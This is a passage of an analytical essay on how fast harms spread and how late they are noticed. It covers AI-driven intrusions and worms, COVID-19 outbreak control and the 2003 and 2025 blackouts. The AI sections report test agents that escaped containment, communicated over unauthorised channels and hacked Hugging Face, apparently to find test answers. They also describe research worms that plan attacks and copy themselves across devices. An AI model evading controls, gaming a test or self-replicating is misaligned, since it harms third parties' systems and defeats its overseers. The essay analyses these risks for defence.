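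Single actions have been very fast, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. A whole campaign can also take only minutes if it needs just a few steps against one target, as in the five-minute case that Microsoft published.

Campaigns against many machines have taken much longer. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the intruder performed 17,600 actions in four and a half days, according to ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Intrusion at Hugging Face*, an aggregator's summary of the forensic evidence. That averages one action every 22 seconds. A person can type commands at that pace, but not for four and a half days without sleep.

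Discovery has often been the slowest of the three. Some breaches by AI agents in 2026 went unnoticed for months, even though the companies running the agents had complete records of what the agents did.

### A worm that works out each attack

The best measurements of an AI worm come from *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., June 2026), which reports an experiment in Toronto. The researchers built a worm that uses an AI model to plan a separate attack on each machine it finds. In each of 15 runs, they released one copy into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, like those in a company's offices, and left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines and took about five days to reach half the network.

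Getting from one machine to half of the 33 takes about four doublings, so the worm's average doubling time was roughly 30 hours, about 50 times as long as Code Red's and more than 10,000 times as long as Slammer's. This average is only a rough guide to spread in a larger network, because growth was not exponential. The worm infected about three machines a day at first, then slowed as the easy targets ran out. A network of 33 machines is probably too small to show whether such a worm would speed up as its copies multiplied.

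The worm is slow because it makes hundreds of calls to the AI model for each target as it examines the machine, chooses an approach, writes the attack and corrects its mistakes. More than half of its attempts to take control of a machine failed, mostly because the model's code contained errors. Other copies of the worm then tried again.

Each copy of Slammer sent about 4,000 probes a second, but only about one address in 57,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so early in the outbreak it infected a new machine about every 14 seconds. Each copy of the Toronto worm made very few attempts, but nearly four in ten produced a new copy.

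The Toronto worm's high success rate is also why patching one flaw does not stop it. WannaCry always entered other machines the same way, which the March 2017 patch blocked. The Toronto worm looks for whatever weakness a machine has. Some of the 33 machines had known software flaws, while others had careless settings or weak passwords, which no software maker can patch. Patching one flaw protects only the machines that have no other weakness.

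The worm also exploited three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. Using details from published notices, it took full control of a machine in 41 of 67 attempts. Guan and colleagues say that such a worm could exploit a new flaw within hours of its publication, before most organisations have installed a patch.

Cleaning infected machines one by one may not work either. The worm has no central part, so surviving copies keep running and can reinfect a cleaned machine. Several times, it changed its own code after a failed attempt. The researchers concluded from this that they could not rely on safeguards inside the machines it controlled, so they kept the barriers around the experiment outside its reach.

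At this speed, defenders have a good chance of stopping the worm if they notice it early. Staff who disconnect a network after a day would probably find about four infected machines, including the one where the worm started. But routine patching is still too slow. After Code Red, most vulnerable machines took sixteen days to be patched, and in that time a worm that doubled every 30 hours could spread from one machine to about 7,000.

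The test conditions mostly favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one weakness, none ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. The AI model also ran on a shared pool of processors instead of on the infected machines, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the spread look faster than a real attacker could manage. But they also put the worm at a disadvantage by deliberately giving it no way to hide. Their paper is a preprint still under peer review. They have withheld the details needed to build the worm, so outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment.

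Guan and colleagues expect defenders to have less time as models become more efficient and run on faster chips. Better models should also make fewer coding mistakes. If the whole process became ten times as fast, the worm would reach half of the same network in 12 hours, which is not much longer than WannaCry spread freely in 2017 but still far slower than Slammer.

### Household devices

Most homes, unlike companies, have no staff who can disconnect the network. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has studied whether AI could spread through homes. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, estimate that small models may be months away from copying themselves between devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. They expect the number of infected devices to double over a period of days, and warn that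 such a worm would be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut off.

TV boxes are slow at running AI. Anthropic's researchers ran one model across 15 of them, which cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. If a worm had to write 100,000 tokens for each new infection, a hypothetical figure, the 15 boxes would take about three days per infection at this speed.

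Anthropic based its estimate of how far such a worm could spread on Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices. At its peak, Kimwolf had more than two million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes. A worm that starts on one device must double 21 times to reach two million, which would take about nine weeks if it doubled every three days.

Nine weeks is much longer than Slammer's ten minutes, but the extra time helps only if people have a way to stop the worm. A worm without a central point could not be stopped the way Hutchins stopped WannaCry's file locking, by registering one web address. Patching may not be possible either. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, says that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one. Persuading millions of people to replace devices that still seem to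 work could easily take longer than nine weeks. A slow outbreak that everyone knew about could therefore remain uncontained.

Zhou and Freeman found that a small model could get itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, could complete many of the steps needed to copy themselves, but they made mistakes when they had to do all the steps in order. A much larger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence on a network of eight simulated Android devices, reaching all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

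However, GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself. Tom's Hardware points out that it has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server throughout the test, while installing a much smaller model on each device. Nobody has shown a small model spreading by itself across consumer devices, because the models that fit on them can't yet do the whole job. The researchers also made it easy to break in by leaving the simulated devices without passwords.

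Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They admit that their estimate of the worm's speed and reach is rough, because it rests on one type of device and one past network of hijacked machines. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told the news agency AFP that the research matched similar recent findings but that nobody had independently verified it. AFP's report, published by ETV Bharat as *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), also mentions critics who accuse Anthropic of encouraging fear of AI to win rules that would hold back smaller rivals.

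A model's size is another obstacle to its spread. Experts interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving a large model across a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. This would help company security teams much more than people with smart devices at home, who are unlikely to monitor their networks.

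The doubling time might shorten during an outbreak. Scripps News reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, copies that inherited notes from earlier attempts succeeded 45% of the time in the first generation and up to 84% in later ones. At 45%, a copy needs an average of 2.2 attempts per success, and at 84% it needs 1.2. If each attempt takes the same time, the worm would spread almost twice as fast after a few generations. People who measured its speed in the first week would then overestimate how long they had to stop it.

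### Ordinary worms written with AI's help

AI could also help people write an ordinary worm. The finished worm would follow fixed instructions without using the model, so its doubling time could be seconds or minutes, as with the worms of 2003 and 2017.

Such worms are rare partly because they are hard to make. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, identifies the main obstacle as the need for an "elite exploit", an attack on widely used software that gives an intruder extensive remote control without the user doing anything. If AI removes this obstacle, more people will be able to start fast worms.

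This would increase the number of triggers without changing how fast each worm spreads. It could also shorten the time between the publication of a flaw and the first worm that exploits it. Calif Research reported in September 2026 that AI had cut the time needed to write a fast worm from months to weeks. This is only one company's account. A gap of weeks would not be new, since Code Red appeared 23 days after Microsoft published the patch. But many English hospitals were unprepared for WannaCry even with eight weeks' notice, and they would do worse with only three weeks.

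GovAI ran a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters to estimate the damage worms could do. The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026, the usual estimate for NotPetya, roughly tripled if elite exploits became widely available. Expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The survey was small and dates from 2025, before Anthropic released its more capable Claude Mythos model. It also doesn't show how likely AI is to make elite exploits common. The survey does suggest that the greatest danger of very fast harm comes from people using AI to write ordinary worms, since worms that run on AI are slow for now. Chandrasekaran says similarly that the biggest current threat in hacking generally is people who use AI to improve their attacks.

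### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's systems, where OpenAI could have stopped them. They did not spread like a worm. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI, Hugging Face and others. AFP reports that they were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

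The dates below come from the two companies and from published accounts of their reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the intrusion began |
|---|---|---|
| May | The behaviour that led to the attack appears in OpenAI's research environment | About 60 days before |
| Weeks before the attack | OpenAI misses or fails to act on several warning signs | Not exactly dated |
| 9 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face begins | 0 |
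| 11–12 July | Over the weekend, the agents move between Hugging Face's internal systems | 2–3 |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends | 4.5 |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face has detected the intrusion, responded to it and told the public | 7 at most |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents probably carried out the attack | 11 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 12 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and outside researchers publish their review | 48 |

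Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week". As the intrusion ended on Monday 13 July, Hugging Face probably noticed and stopped it that same day. If so, its response time was about four and a half days, almost all of which passed before it noticed the intrusion. The company used its own AI for much of the detection and analysis. The intruders reached some internal datasets and several digital credentials that Hugging Face's services use, but the company found no sign that they had altered any of its public models.

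OpenAI took longer to discover the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials. It found out that its agents were responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials. The attack had ended about a week earlier, so OpenAI's ability to stop its agents did not help Hugging Face.

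The intrusion looks more like harm at a steady rate than like copying, although the number of attackers did grow. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, another research organisation, reviewed the agents' messages and found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents could recruit only others that OpenAI was already running, so OpenAI's test limited how many there could be. Nobody has published a doubling time for the attack, and the total of 17,600 actions does not show how quickly it grew from day to day.

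### Breaches that nobody noticed for months

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had reviewed the records of its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest breach was in April, so Anthropic took three to four months to find it.

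Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with the company's testing partner had left the simulation connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out of their test environment.

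The models' actions were on record all along, so Anthropic could have discovered the breaches earlier by reading the transcripts. Similarly, an AI agent gained access to a Medicare portal, a website of a government health-insurance scheme, in June 2026, but people discovered this only in August.

The breaches in Anthropic's tests did not grow while they went undiscovered, because the tests had finished. But if Anthropic had found the first breach soon after it happened, it could have checked the internet connections of its other tests and might have prevented the next two.

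### Late discovery or fast spread

The main failure in 2026 seems to have been late discovery, and the speed of AI seems to have had little to do with it. The timelines support this, because a company with weeks of warning does not need to react as fast as an AI acts. OpenAI's agents had been showing the relevant behaviour for two months when they attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several signs that the models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments.

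OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the safeguards OpenAI uses on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is OpenAI's judgement of its own safeguards, made after the event. If it is right, OpenAI also had the means to notice the attack but wasn't using them in its research.

OpenAI also failed to act on some of the signs, so the problem was not only late discovery. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes gaps in both monitoring and governance. Better alarms help an organisation notice warnings, but it also needs somebody with the duty and authority to stop the test when a warning appears. In its report, OpenAI plans more monitoring and a centralised process for responding to incidents.

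According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, meaning that the agents were willing to do things their developers did not want. If the agents had stayed within their task, there would have been no breach to discover. Anthropic's breaches were also preventable, by checking the network connection before the first test. Earlier discovery would have limited the consequences of these mistakes but would not have prevented them.

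The evidence about OpenAI's warnings also comes mainly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page review is the most detailed independent account of the attack, but it doesn't cover May and June, when OpenAI had its best chance to prevent the attack.

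No AI system has yet spread quickly in the real world, so these cases cannot show that fast spread is unimportant. The agents in the 2026 incidents depended on computers that a laboratory controlled, and they stopped when the laboratory ended the test or the victim shut them out. Late discovery did fairly little harm there, but it would do much more with a worm that ran on stolen machines. Anthropic took at least three months to find its first breach. In that time, a worm that doubled every three days would double about 30 times, and it needs only 21 doublings to reach two million devices. If people took as long to find an AI worm as they took to find the breaches of 2026, even a slow one could finish spreading before anyone noticed it.

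## Disease outbreaks, which spread slowly and are noticed late

Disease outbreaks can grow slowly and still escape control because people notice them late. SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) killed about 800 people between 2002 and 2004 before health services contained it. But the related virus that causes COVID-19 has killed millions and still circulates. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026) say in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* that a key reason for the difference is that people often pass on the COVID-19 virus while they have no symptoms.

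### Three quantities that describe an outbreak

- Incubation period: the time between a person's infection and their first symptoms. Among the first 425 confirmed COVID-19 cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan, it averaged 5.2 days, and for one person in 20 it was longer than 12.5 days, according to *The Novel Coronavirus*.
- Generation interval: the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Researchers can rarely pin down the moment of infection, so they often measure the serial interval, the time between the first person's symptoms and the second person's.
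- Reproduction number: the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Epidemiologists write R₀ for its value at the start of an outbreak, when nobody is immune or taking precautions. An outbreak grows while the number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

The reproduction number has no unit of time, so it doesn't give the speed of an outbreak. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, combine it with the generation interval, Tg, to get a rough doubling time:

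T ≈ ln 2 × Tg / (R₀ − 1).

Suppose two diseases both have an R₀ of 3. Infections double about once a day if the generation interval is 3 days, and about once every ten days if it is 30 days.

The incubation period doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects when anyone notices the outbreak. If people become infectious only after they feel ill, a long incubation period delays both the spread and its detection, and few infections go unnoticed. If people become infectious before they feel ill, the outbreak grows while its carriers have no reason to see a doctor.

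Many people with COVID-19 seem to have infected others before they felt ill. *Serial Interval of COVID-19 among Publicly Reported Confirmed Cases* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2020) found that, in 468 Chinese cases, the average time between one person's first symptoms and those of the person they infected was 3.96 days, which is shorter than the average incubation period in Wuhan. In 12.6% of the reports, the evidence directly indicated transmission before symptoms. The true share was probably higher, because symptom dates prove early transmission only when the second person falls ill first.

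Even after symptoms start, an outbreak takes time to notice. The early Wuhan patients saw a doctor about five days after falling ill and entered hospital after about 12. Including the incubation period, about 17 days passed between infection and hospital admission. In that time, one infection became five or six if infections doubled every seven days, or about 50 if they doubled every three days. Counts of hospital patients therefore reflect infections from more than two weeks earlier, and they can keep rising well after a measure has started to work.

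### When isolation and tracing are enough

Fraser and colleagues studied when health services could control a new disease without a vaccine or treatment. They considered two simple measures, isolating people who have symptoms, and tracing and quarantining the people they met.

The important quantity, besides R₀, is θ, the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or from people who never have any. Isolating people with symptoms can't prevent these infections. If isolation immediately removes a share ε of the people who develop symptoms, the reproduction number falls to

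R = R₀ × (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)).

The first term in the brackets is transmission that isolation can't reach, and the second is transmission from people with symptoms whom it misses. With perfect isolation (ε = 1), the second term disappears and R = R₀θ. The outbreak then shrinks if

θ < 1/R₀.

Measures that begin when symptoms appear can stop an outbreak only if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average before then. Similarly, address blocking stopped a computer worm when each infected machine infected fewer than one other on average before it was blocked.

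Suppose R₀ is 3 and θ is 11%, the upper limit for SARS. Isolating everyone with symptoms lowers R to 0.33, and isolating 90% of them lowers it to 0.6. Isolating only 75% leaves R just below 1, so a slightly lower rate would let the outbreak grow.

Fraser and colleagues compared four diseases in this way. The table's fourth column is 1/R₀, the highest value of θ at which perfect isolation alone could work.

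| Disease | R₀ | Estimated θ | Limit on θ | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 (Hong Kong) | Under 11% | 25–50% | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 10–25% | Isolation needs effective tracing as well |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30–50% | 5% at the highest R₀ | Very hard to control, even with both |
| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | Over 80% | 20% at the highest R₀ | Both would have done little early on |

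The influenza estimates are weak. The upper limit on R₀ comes from an outbreak in one boys' boarding school in 1978, and part of the estimate of θ comes from an unpublished experiment in a Soviet laboratory. But even if R₀ were only 3, perfect isolation would fail for any θ above 33%, and most of the estimated range is above that.

HIV is the slowest of these diseases but the hardest to control by isolation and tracing. Years can pass between infection and AIDS, and people can infect others throughout that time.

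The condition θ < 1/R₀ has no term for time because Fraser and colleagues assumed that isolation starts as soon as symptoms do. Any delay adds transmission that isolation can't prevent, which has the same effect as raising θ. During the SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, patients continued to reach hospital two days or more after falling ill. This delay was tolerable because patients had the most virus in their bodies five to ten days after symptoms began. People with influenza are infectious for only three or four days, so with a two-day delay, most transmission would happen before isolation.

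Fraser and colleagues described their results as a best case. They assumed that everyone in a community was equally likely to meet everyone else, and that tracers found every contact. Thompson and colleagues add that isolation and tracing can fail once cases outnumber the staff or tests available, and that people may not follow the rules. However, widespread testing can find infected people who feel well, which makes a disease with a high θ easier to control.

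"Under control" can mean that a disease has disappeared from an area, that its reproduction number is below 1, or that the number of severe cases stays manageable. The second meaning is closest to "contained" as used for worms and markets. The third can describe an uncontained outbreak, because a country can keep its hospitals running while infections are still growing.

COVID-19 was hard to control by isolation alone. The first Wuhan study put its R₀ at 2.2, at which isolation alone could work if θ were no more than 45%. Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, later put R₀ at 5.7, which would lower that limit to 18%. They concluded that stopping transmission would take early and strong social distancing as well as tracing and quarantine.

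### How many times COVID-19 doubled before Wuhan closed

The COVID-19 outbreak appeared in Wuhan in early December 2019, and the city went into lockdown about 50 days later, on 23 January 2020, according to *Data-based analysis, modelling and forecasting of the COVID-19 outbreak*. How many times the outbreak doubled in that period depends heavily on which estimate of the doubling time is right. *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence* lists early estimates from 2.9 to 7.4 days, and Sanche and colleagues estimated 2.3 to 3.3 days.

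| Doubling time | Doublings in 50 days | Infections from one person |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 days | 6.8 | About 110 |
| 4.6 days | 10.9 | About 1,900 |
| 3.3 days | 15.2 | About 36,000 |
| 2.9 days | 17.2 | About 155,000 |
| 2.3 days | 21.7 | About 3.5 million |

The first and last rows are implausible for an outbreak that started with one infection in early December. Research teams estimated that between 12,400 and 75,815 people in Wuhan had caught the virus by 22–25 January. Growing from one infection to those totals takes 14 to 16 doublings, or one every 3.1 to 3.7 days.

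The slower estimates could still be right if the virus had been spreading unnoticed before December or had started with many infections at once. One team estimated a doubling time of 7.3 days and a total of 12,400 infections, which would date the outbreak to mid-October if it began with one infection. The figure of 14 to 16 doublings is more certain than any of the doubling times because it depends only on the size of the outbreak and the assumption of a single first infection.

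*Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* estimates that officials identified only 5% of the infections in Wuhan between 1 and 22 January. A count that includes one infection in 20 is more than four doublings behind the real total.

The lockdown stopped the outbreak's growth in Wuhan. *Early epidemiological assessment of the transmission potential and virulence of coronavirus disease* estimates that the reproduction number there fell from 3.49 to 0.84 after 23 January. By 10 February, however, 24 other countries had reported 319 cases, and each had to contain its own outbreak.

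### What a week was worth

*Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and Shaman, 2020) estimated how many infections and deaths earlier action would have prevented. The study fitted a model of the virus's spread between counties to reported cases, deaths and people's movements, and used it to estimate how transmission fell after 15 March 2020, as states brought in restrictions. It then simulated the epidemic up to 3 May with the same changes in transmission happening earlier. In the preprint, making the changes one week earlier avoided about 56% of reported infections and 54% of deaths, and making them two weeks earlier avoided more than 80% of both.

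The preprint also tested what happens if states lift restrictions and infections start growing again. Reported cases kept falling for almost two weeks because of the delay between infection and diagnosis, so officials watching the case counts would have thought reopening was safe.

The calculation assumes that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier. Johns Hopkins' review of the preprint, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, calls this problematic because people might have complied less when the threat seemed smaller. The review also objects that the model treats all restrictions as a single measure and counts changes that people made on their own as effects of the restrictions. The model's commuting data dated from 2011–2015, and its results may not apply outside large cities. Pei and colleagues acknowledged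 that their assumptions were idealised.

Studies of other countries also found that timing had large effects. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* describes a model by Dehning and colleagues, in which moving Germany's social distancing five days earlier or later changed the total number of cases at least threefold. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* simulated England's epidemic with the same measures starting one week earlier and found that confirmed cases by 1 June fell from 158,339 to 40,947. Starting two weeks earlier reduced them to 10,494. Each week of earlier action divided the simulated total by almost four, as expected for an outbreak that doubles every 3.6 days.

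This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the models all assume that early growth is exponential and that control measures would have worked equally well on an earlier date. If either assumption failed, all the models would be wrong. They still give a reasonable idea of how much delay worsens an outbreak during unrestrained growth, but their exact percentages are less reliable.

### Why slow growth did not leave spare time

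The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Britain began its mandatory lockdown 53 days later, on 23 March. Wuhan had taken about as long to lock down after its first cases.

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, limited testing and inadequate surveillance hid the virus's spread, and the government lacked urgency. By 13 March 2020, it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that the inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month" and found that government activity had slowed during the school holiday.

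The inquiry concluded that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, a 48% cut in first-wave deaths, according to the British Medical Association's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*. This is smaller than the 74% fall in cases in the other English simulation, probably partly because that simulation brought forward both the advice to keep apart and the lockdown, while the inquiry's figure covers only the lockdown.

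Early-warning surveillance is meant to shorten the first part of the response, which for a new disease often depends on one person. *Containing the Threat*, an article on Ebola, describes initial recognition as the most difficult part of controlling an outbreak, because an alert health worker has to notice an unusual illness or a cluster of cases. Thompson and colleagues add that this is harder when other infections with similar symptoms are common. Testing samples from people who aren't obviously ill, or testing sewage for a virus's genetic material, can give an earlier warning because it doesn't depend on anyone seeing a doctor. But a laboratory can test for a specific new virus only after someone has identified it, and a warning is useful only if officials act on it.

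Governments were also slow to act even when they had the information. In autumn 2020, Britain had tests, case counts and experience of the first wave. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and it introduced a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October, 18 days later. In England, the government imposed weak restrictions despite warnings and then locked down on 5 November.

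Some of this delay happens because the remedy is so disruptive. A company that disconnects its network for a day loses some business, whereas a lockdown closes schools and workplaces for millions of people. The inquiry found that lockdown left "lasting scars", especially on children. The best time to act is when the fewest people are ill, which is when a lockdown is hardest to justify. But the inquiry also found that the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if restrictions had come sooner.

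### What weeks allow that seconds do not

Slow growth still lets people change course during an outbreak, which they can't do against a fast computer worm. During the SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, public announcements encouraged people to seek care sooner, and the delay before patients reached hospital shortened. In 2021, after two waves of COVID-19, all four governments in the United Kingdom postponed their planned easing of restrictions when the more contagious Delta variant appeared, which gave more people time to get vaccinated.

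A pandemic also goes through more doublings before it runs out of people to infect. The Slammer worm had infected nearly every vulnerable machine after about 16 doublings, but a virus that starts in one person needs about 33 to reach the world's population. After 16, it has infected about 65,000 people, and nearly all the harm it could do is still preventable. A late response to an outbreak can therefore prevent far more of the harm than a late response to a worm.

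Countries facing the same virus had very different results. Thompson and colleagues report that mass testing and contact tracing, which the public accepted, reduced deaths in South Korea early in the pandemic, while Italy and Britain needed stricter measures. Australia and New Zealand tried to eliminate transmission within their borders. These countries also differed in population, geography and timing, but the virus's natural speed clearly did not determine the outcome.

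Vaccines show what people can do with enough time, but they can't help unless something else slows the outbreak first. Britain approved its first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, a year after the first cases in Wuhan. An outbreak that kept doubling every 3.6 days would double 33 times in only four months. Distancing, isolation and contact tracing slowed the spread enough for the vaccine to arrive while it could still save many lives. Treatment for HIV took much longer to arrive, but drugs that make infected people less infectious eventually helped to slow that pandemic.

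### What AI changes

The main worry about AI is that it could help more people start an outbreak. It doesn't alter how often people meet or how long they take to fall ill. The best public test of this worry so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus. Both groups of participants could use the internet, and one could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a participant was in.

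Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, a difference too small to be meaningful. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

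So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Experts and forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The trial also left out important parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and combining the steps, so it could overstate what a novice could do alone. But it may understate what current models offer, because the participants had only four hours of training in using AI and the newest model they used came out in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the two funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority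 over the design.

AI developers judge the risk more by what their models can do for skilled users. They set capability thresholds in advance and call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it hasn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. That assessment is compatible with the trial's results, because experts can spot and correct a model's mistakes better than novices can. But Anthropic is judging its own product, and a capability threshold doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

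A deliberate release could also leave less time to respond than a natural outbreak. Natural outbreaks often start with a few infections in one place, which is when isolation and tracing work best. An outbreak that started with 100 infections would skip more than six doublings, or about three weeks at a doubling time of 3.3 days. If the infections were in several countries, each country would need its own tracing teams at the same time. But similar clusters of an unusual illness in places with no travel between them would raise the alarm earlier, if health agencies compared their reports quickly.

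## Fast harm and whether it can be undone: power grids and weapons

How fast a harm spreads and whether people can undo it are separate questions. COVID-19 killed people over months and years, and nobody can reverse those deaths. The flash crash of 2010 lasted minutes, and exchanges agreed that day to cancel its worst trades.

Harm is reversible to the extent that people can later restore what was lost. Reversing harm goes further than containing it. Almost every reversal is partial, because it takes time and money and some losses remain.

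| Case | Time the harm took to spread | What people restored | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades cancelled after the 2010 crash | Minutes | Money and shares | Losses on trades that stood |
| Computers that NotPetya wiped at Maersk | Seven minutes | Working computers, in ten days | Business lost in the meantime |
| Iberian blackout of 2025 | About half a minute | Nearly all power, within 19 hours | Most of a day's work and trade |
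| Deaths from COVID-19 | Months to years | Nothing | The lives |

The slowest harm in the table is the only one that nobody could reverse at all, but its speed is not the reason. A car crash can kill someone in a second, while refunds can mostly undo the harm from a billing program that overcharges customers slightly for years. NotPetya is a better comparison because it attacked companies with and without clean backups in the same way. Only those with clean backups recovered their data.

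Restoring power can also come too late to prevent deaths. Most households can manage a day without electricity, but a patient who depends on a ventilator at home may not survive it. Anderson and Bell estimated in *Lights Out* (2012) that the August 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

### Two blackouts

Power grids can fail in cascades. When a line disconnects, its power immediately shifts to other lines, which may overload and disconnect too. Operators can't pause the grid while they work out what is wrong, because power stations have to produce electricity at the moment people use it.

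The 2003 blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada that was home to about 50 million people. It began slowly, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). At 14:14, computers began to fail at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, and its control room lost its alarms without staff realising. Three of the company's main lines failed between 15:05 and 15:57, while staff made many phone calls about the trouble. The smaller lines in northern Ohio then began to collapse.

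At 16:05:57 another main line disconnected, and the failure started to spread beyond Ohio. The north-east separated from the rest of the eastern grid at 16:10:45, and by 16:12 the region had split into electrical islands. People had almost two hours to prevent the cascade but only about six minutes to stop it once it was spreading. The Task Force concluded that the blackout had been preventable.

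The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was much faster. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, describes it as the first on the continental grid to involve a cascade of generator disconnections along with rising voltage. Many generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a flow that sustains the electric and magnetic fields in equipment but does no useful work. If voltage rises too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves. They then stop absorbing reactive power, so voltage rises further and more generators disconnect.

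Voltage had been unusually variable since about 10:30. Just after noon, power began to swing across the European grid, and Spanish and French operators took steps that calmed the swings but also raised voltage. The Spanish government's inquiry found that operators had switched off eight reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) when voltage was low during the swings. They connected five between 12:26 and 12:28 as voltage recovered.

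The final sequence, in Spanish time, comes from the government's inquiry and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026):

- 12:32:00. Voltage starts to climb across Spain. At one substation it rises from 413 to 428 kilovolts in 57 seconds.
- 12:32:57. Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada.
- 12:33:16. Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz.
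- 12:33:17. A further 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces.
- 12:33:18. Generators begin to disconnect in large numbers.
- 12:33:21. The main lines to France and Morocco disconnect.
- 12:33:30. Voltage reaches zero.

The three large losses added up to only about 8% of mainland Spain's electricity demand, but the mass disconnection began 21 seconds after the first. Operators still had spare reactors, with only about 58% of reactor capacity connected at 12:32. But staff had to connect them by hand, and Power Magazine reports that they had no time to decide and act.

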